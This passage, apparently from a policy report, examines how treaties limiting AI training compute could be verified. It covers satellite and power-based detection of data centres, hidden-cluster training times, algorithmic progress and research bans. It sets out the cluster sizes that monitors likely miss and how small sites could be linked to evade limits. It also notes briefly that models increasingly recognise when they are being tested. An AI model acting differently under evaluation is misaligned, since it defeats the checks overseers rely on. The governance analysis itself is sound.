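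Most of these chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, mostly covers the United States, and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. Some chips counted as sold are still with server manufacturers or awaiting installation. Under a treaty, inspectors could find many of the rest by asking the owners.

Ownership is better known, but the estimates are less precise than a figure like 15.7 million suggests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates describes how researchers divide Nvidia's sales among buyers using the company's comments on its earnings, analysts' estimates and customers' capital spending. They raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13%, for example, because Meta's spending had grown. Nvidia sold roughly 2.7 million H100-generation chips in 2024, so a difference of two percentage points would be 54,000 chips, enough for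 54 clusters of 1,000. Errors of this size matter little when comparing companies but are far too large for finding a secret cluster. A monitor with access to Nvidia's sales records would have much more precise estimates.

Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch did not trace to a particular company, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. It is much lower than the 4.6 million AI chips that CSIS projected China would have by the end of 2025, probably in part because many chips sold in China are slower than an H100.

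Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the limit assumes that known owners don't hide chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, led by Google with about a quarter. Knowing that Google owned the chips would not reassure a Chinese official who suspected a secret American training run. Governments also need to know where the chips are and what they are doing, which ownership records don't show.

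### Searching satellite images

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company statements or building permits, and then looks for it in satellite images. An AI data centre differs from a warehouse or factory in combining cooling equipment around the building or on its roof with a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

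They can also estimate a site's power from its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

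The method works on some Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. But Huawei was not hiding this site, and the owners of most other sites in the database were not hiding theirs either.

Clymer's test is the main evidence on how small a data centre can be before satellites miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

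The test included only four small sites, and a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The largest site missed was 3.2 MW, so the test gives no information about sites between that size and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites Clymer included. If there were ten, a program that usually missed a quarter of such sites would have had about a 6% chance of finding them all. They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads for every million buildings scanned.

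Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The test is decent evidence that satellites can find large data centres, but only weak evidence of the size below which satellites start to miss them.

### Cooling and power draw

Cooling is another reason to expect detection to get harder below 10 MW. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes that heat changes with the size of the site.

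| Size of cluster | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000 H100-equivalents** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| **1,000 H100-equivalents** | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| **100 H100-equivalents** | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | Ordinary commercial buildings of all kinds |

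Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants are economic only for cooling loads above about 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs that much cooling but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

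Air-cooled chillers can cool a cluster of 1,000 H100s. These are long boxes on the roof or the ground, and many ordinary buildings have them. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside, and a government can refuse to let them fly over.

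Even at 10 MW, a search for cooling equipment can miss a data centre. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Electricity records offer a second way to search. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a data centre's use stays fairly flat. Among sites that draw at least 10 MW, this pattern narrows the search a good deal. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size. The IAEA already inspects about 1,300 nuclear facilities, so visiting every data centre in the estimate would be a large but feasible job. However, the estimate probably missed many Chinese and company-owned sites.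 Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, and the US government had identified 137 such mines.

With a threshold of 0.1 MW, the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and the United States alone has millions of other businesses with similar demand. The number of data centres above 1 MW must be between 1,325 and 30,000. Cold-storage warehouses, large hospitals and telephone exchanges that draw more than 1 MW also use power day and night. The monitor also needs the electricity company's records, which a cheating government could withhold or change.

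Both methods detect power rather than computation, so the size of cluster they can find depends on how efficient its chips are. Epoch AI's figures for the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis imply that 10 MW supports about 11,800 H100-equivalents there. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, 10 MW supports only about 4,800. A hidden cluster of Huawei's chips would therefore be easier to find than an equally powerful one built with the best American chips. As chips become more efficient, owners will be able to fit more computation into a building that satellites may miss.

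### How long a hidden cluster would need

Whether it matters that small clusters are hard to find depends on what an agreement forbids. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the time a cluster needs to reach a threshold of C operations:

T = C / (N × P × U)

With 10,000 chips, 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

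or about 290 days. The table gives the time for other thresholds and sizes of cluster.

| Threshold | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| **10²⁷ FLOP** | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

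These times would be about half as long in eight-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use.

Suppose that monitors can find any site with more than 10,000 chips but no smaller site. The largest cluster they would miss would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the training limit that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose, and its chips might wear out first. It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in most of a year, which gives other sources some time to reveal it, and 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in three days, and a cluster a tenth of the size would take only a month.

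To rule out a forbidden run lasting a year, a monitor would have to find clusters as small as about 80,000 chips for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, 8,000 for 10²⁶, 800 for 10²⁵ and 80 for 10²⁴. Satellites could probably find a cluster of 80,000 chips, might find one of 8,000 and would almost certainly miss one of 80.

Larger data centres also give more warning before the run starts. The largest AI data centres can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and satellites can photograph most of the work. The owner of 1,000 chips can put them in an existing building, so there may be no new construction to photograph.

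### Deliberate concealment

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the chips. An owner who wants to hide them can weaken most of the signals that searchers rely on. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so a determined government might be able to exceed even a limit set at that level. The same cluster would need 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

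They also say that researchers have not studied concealment enough and that its possible effects are very uncertain in both directions. The range is their judgement, not an experimental result, and it leaves out whatever intelligence agencies can do in secret. A large hidden site would still need chips, builders and money, and any of these might reveal it.

### Informants, accounts and intelligence

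Those more optimistic about finding hidden chips reply that satellites are only one source of evidence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that independent methods work better together. For example, a building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill, and nearby acoustic or vibration sensors could help confirm a suspicion.

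Financial records are the best tested of these sources. Epoch AI, which has no legal power to demand documents, has used them to trace more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing power to named companies. But small clusters are harder to find this way because they cost little compared with a large company's total spending. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so one of 10 MW would cost around $380 million and one of 1 MW around $38 million. An auditor could easily overlook $38 million in the accounts of Microsoft, whose capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion, though not so easily in those of a small company with no obvious reason to buy AI chips.

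The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, as Baker and colleagues point out. If n people know and each has an independent chance r of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 1%, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported within a year, and one with 20 people has an 18% chance. Nobody knows the value of r, which would be lower where the government punishes informers severely. But the formula shows why human sources become less useful as sites get smaller, as satellites do.

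Informants have a mixed record of exposing hidden weapons programmes. One helped inspectors understand Iraq's enrichment programme in 1991, but the Soviet Union hid the scale of Biopreparat's work for about fifteen years, even though it had tens of thousands of employees. A tip that takes years to arrive would be useless against a training run that lasts a month, unless the informant had seen the owner gathering the chips long before the run. Intelligence agencies might be faster, but Baker and colleagues point out that other countries find it hard to check the agencies' findings. A government might also keep quiet about a hidden data centre to protect the spy who found it.

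Combining sources works best when each is already fairly good. Suppose satellites have a 90% chance of finding a large site, financial records 60% and informants 50%. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one finds the site is 98%. If the chances for a small site are 10%, 20% and 10%, the combined chance is only 35%. These numbers are invented, but the evidence on cooling, cost and staffing suggests that all three chances fall as sites shrink.

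Epoch's work gives some evidence that using several sources improves results. Its six estimates of the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. They drew on sources such as company statements, cooling equipment and the number of chips. In just over a year, Epoch also raised the share of the world's AI computing power it had located from about 15% to 46%. This is good evidence that a small group of researchers can find and measure large sites that are in the open, but it doesn't test whether they could find hidden ones. To test that, a company or government would have to conceal a few clusters of different sizes and let a separate team search for them.

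*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, nevertheless finds that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, although some would need major investment. This is plausible for agreements about the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says its much lower limit would also be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. But satellites would probably miss a cluster just big enough to break that limit, so the draft relies on informants, accounts and intelligence. Nobody has measured how often these would succeed.

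## Whether a limit on compute still limits capability

Counting chips limits what AI systems can do only if dangerous models take many chips to train. The most capable models still do, but the compute needed to reach any given level of capability is falling quickly. A government could account for every chip in the world, and a rival could still train the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent without exceeding the limit.

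Developers lower the compute a capability needs by finding better algorithms and better training data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and measure it as the factor g by which the compute needed falls each year. A capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years.

### Estimates of the rate

The best-known estimate of g, about 3, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates it as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and reason.

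Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about 6. They first placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to see how much capability rises with compute alone. This gave a slope of 0.168. Among leading models, capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 points a year, which they attributed to better software, so

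g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The slope is the least reliable part of the estimate. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of 4, the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives the highest estimates. He measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each capability level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

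Scher's estimates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that developers may tune newer models to the tests. When Scher removed two models that critics consider inefficient, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. Although the two disagreed about the method, their forecasts were fairly close. The critic expected the compute needed for one capability level to fall about 13-fold in the following year, and Scher forecast 20-fold catch-up progress, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

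Ho reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. He calls the evidence shoddy, and his best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A factor of 3 a year therefore looks too low for planning a treaty, though no one knows by how much.

The table applies three of the rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation would now need about eight years to reach it.

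| Annual fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time until it drops below 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 1,000 H100s, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 times** | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 107 days |
| **6 times** | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.6 years | 13 days |
| **16 times** | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.7 years | 17 hours |

At 60 times a year, the last figure would be about 20 minutes, which is a good reason to doubt that the rate could last three years.

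Even the slower rates would make hidden chips much harder to find. To rule out a secret year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP, monitors have to find clusters of about 8,000 H100s, which satellites might be able to do. Three years later, to rule out a model of the same ability, they would have to find clusters of about 300 H100s if the compute required falls threefold each year, or 37 if it falls sixfold, and satellites would almost certainly miss clusters of either size.

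### Whether the fall would continue under a limit

All these rates come from years when developers were also increasing their compute, and some of the progress may depend on that increase. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an older kind of language model with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The study's extrapolations suggest that two changes whose benefits grow with compute, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023.

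If so, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress too, because developers could no longer get the gains that appear only in larger runs. But the study's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Scale also doesn't explain all progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

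Ho thinks that better data explains much of the progress. One source of such data is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy existing capabilities, but it doesn't by itself produce a model more capable than the best one available to copy. A compute limit should therefore be more effective at restricting capabilities that no model has yet than those that some model already has, which is a reason to agree on a limit early.

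A cap would still slow progress considerably. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If better algorithms add a factor of 6, developers' effective compute grows 30-fold each year, and a perfectly enforced cap would reduce that to 6-fold. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the cap would remove a little under half of the growth in capability (ln 5 / ln 30 ≈ 47%). Governments could gain years from this, but the models they feared would still be developed eventually.

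### Computation when a model answers

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out intermediate steps and check them before they reply. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on three tests of science and mathematics, an ordinary model would have needed 10 times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size.

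The European Union's AI Act uses a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. On those three tests, a reasoning model trained just below that threshold might match an ordinary model trained with nearly 10²⁶ FLOP. *The Inference Gap* warns that developers can train a model below a threshold, then use heavy computation when running it to reach leading capabilities without the extra oversight.

How far this can go is unclear. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, thinks the consequences depend on whether companies spend the extra computation on serving users or on training better models internally. An earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), says that performance often levels off, so someone who gave a model of GPT-4's ability 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. Researchers can raise that ceiling, but doing so takes time and skill. The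 earlier version also notes that a revised threshold would have to depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, which would be much harder to enforce.

Chip counts are more useful here than they are against better algorithms, because the extra computation has to be repeated for every answer. Someone who uses 1,000 times as much computation on each answer gets a thousandth as many answers from the same chips. A small hidden cluster could then solve a few hard problems but could not run a large workforce of AI agents. This reduces the risk somewhat, unless the owner needs only a few answers. The limit also weakens over time as algorithms improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to run models of fixed ability by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

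### Further training and training across sites

Copying a strong model avoids much of the compute needed to train one from scratch. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That is four times the limit for new models in the paper's draft agreement. Anyone with a copy can train it further using a small fraction of the original training compute.

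Ho's review includes an estimate that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute. If a new technique of that kind worked on DeepSeek-R1, the result might perform like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The gain could well be smaller, since the model has already had extensive post-training and such techniques help with some tasks much more than others. But if applying it took less than 10²² FLOP, the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could finish the training within about 18 days at 40% utilisation, or about a week in faster eight-bit arithmetic.

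A developer evading the limit could link many small clusters for larger training runs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI researcher's study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls this one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on unmonitored chips while still using a lot of compute. The obstacle is the time spent sending data between sites, which could total five years for a trillion-weight model over a ten-gigabit link. That would fall to about 18 days if the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps rather than every step. Leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train with less communication. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, needs fewer exchanges than ordinary training.

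Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, so that each is too small to hold its share of the work, or lower the number of chips an owner may keep without declaring them. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, although a competent cheat might disguise them. The memory cap seems the most promising because inspectors can check compliance on the hardware itself, though only for chips they have found.

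### Limits on deployed capability

A government might accept that rivals will train strong models and try to limit which ones they put to use. Monitors of data centres could then estimate how many copies of a model a party can run. To produce each piece of text, a model performs about two operations for every weight it uses, so

copies ≤ N × P × U / (2 × W × r)

where W is the number of weights in use and r is how many pieces of text each copy writes per second. Take a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, with each copy writing 50 pieces a second, and chips that achieve 10% of their peak speed. One H100 then supports about 10 copies, and 10,000 support about 100,000. That could tell a government whether its rival is able to run an AI workforce the size of a city's or only of an office's.

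However, the formula needs W, which depends on the model the chips are running. Chip counts and power readings don't reveal which model that is or what it can do.

Barnett describes filling the gap either with software that looks for forbidden work in what the chips process or with proof that the chips run only approved models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, favours a list of approved models over a list of banned ones, because nobody can reliably rule out that an unlisted model is dangerous. But he notes that companies keep their hardware and software designs secret, which makes it hard to prove which model a chip is running. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

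A small installation could escape all of this. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. They could hold such a model and, on the assumptions above, run about 160 copies of it.

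Deleting the forbidden model would not guarantee that every copy was gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and training makes it harder because developers keep many copies of the weights on different chips during a run and save more at regular intervals. Many copies therefore exist before anyone has tried to steal one. A developer who wanted to keep a copy would also find it easier than an outsider would to extract the weights from secure hardware.

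If a developer shares a model's weights with a few partners, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, although they couldn't prove that they had. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a limit on deployment can cover only large services. Barnett argues that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained, since restraining their use afterwards would be far harder. He is probably right about models whose weights have leaked. If a model stays inside one company and needs thousands of chips to be dangerous, a limit on deployment could still help.

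### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban some AI research to slow algorithmic progress directly, which means controlling knowledge as well as factories and equipment. Allied inspectors in Germany had little success controlling knowledge, because the engineers kept their skills. In his 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 ways to check such a ban but does not decide which research it should cover.

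Some measures are familiar, such as whistleblowers, interviews and search warrants. A newer one is to have an AI system read all the code at a declared company and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors could also review every training run on monitored chips for methods that were unknown when the treaty began. This is one of the better ideas because a secret team that invented a better algorithm on a few hidden chips could not then use it in a large monitored data centre without revealing it to inspectors.

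The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of those who matter to leading AI development. He guesses that criminalizing their work would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort dropped to 10% and progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would take about 26 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Without the ban, at a sixfold reduction per year, it would take 2.6 years. Even a moderately effective research ban would do more to preserve a compute limit than any improvement in counting chips.

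But the 10% is speculative, as Scher says, and the ban would be very hard to verify. He cites Barnett's finding that developers created about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and many ideas that work in small tests fail in big ones, so a secret team would still be at a disadvantage.

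Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to get worse if AI systems learn to do the research themselves. A cheat would then need chips but few people, so interviews and whistleblowers would reveal little. One response would be to stop developers from building such systems, for example by capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of research skill. He also warns that governments could misuse these powers for surveillance or political repression, or suppress harmless research by mistake. A physicist whose methods resemble those of an AI laboratory might reasonably object to monitoring software on her work computer.

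### Lowering the threshold or testing the models

Supporters of compute limits can propose lowering the limit as algorithms improve and a given capability requires less compute. The draft treaty lets the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. If compute requirements fell by a factor of 6 each year, the parties would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² FLOP after two years to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

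They would also have to shrink the clusters that owners may keep undeclared. At 40% utilisation, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the threshold of the draft's ban, or about two years using eight-bit arithmetic. To preserve that margin, the allowance would have to fall below three H100s after one year and below half of one after two. Within about two and a half years, it would equal a single gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed. At the rate of 3, the allowance would take four years to fall to that level. Barnett expects compute limits would probably become infeasible if one such card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

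*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* draws the related conclusion that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start. Lowering the threshold therefore keeps the limit effective for a few more years, but each cut would extend monitoring to more universities and small companies that pose little risk. This approach works for much longer when combined with an effective ban on research.

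The alternative is to test the models. A test works the same way however much compute the developer used, so better algorithms don't make it less effective. Scher would have outside evaluators look for unexplained gains in ability, which could reveal forbidden research or training. But tests can show that a model has an ability much more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. An evaluator who sees a model design a weapon knows that it can, but if the model fails, the evaluator may not have found the right way to ask. Scher says researchers cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models are becoming more aware of when someone is testing them. He would treat test results as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof.

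*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own. Inspectors could use a threshold to choose which declared models to test closely, with evaluators working inside the laboratory if governments allow it. That would deal with much of the drift among developers who cooperate. It would not catch a developer who trains a model in secret, has no reason to bring it to an evaluator, and needs fewer chips every year.
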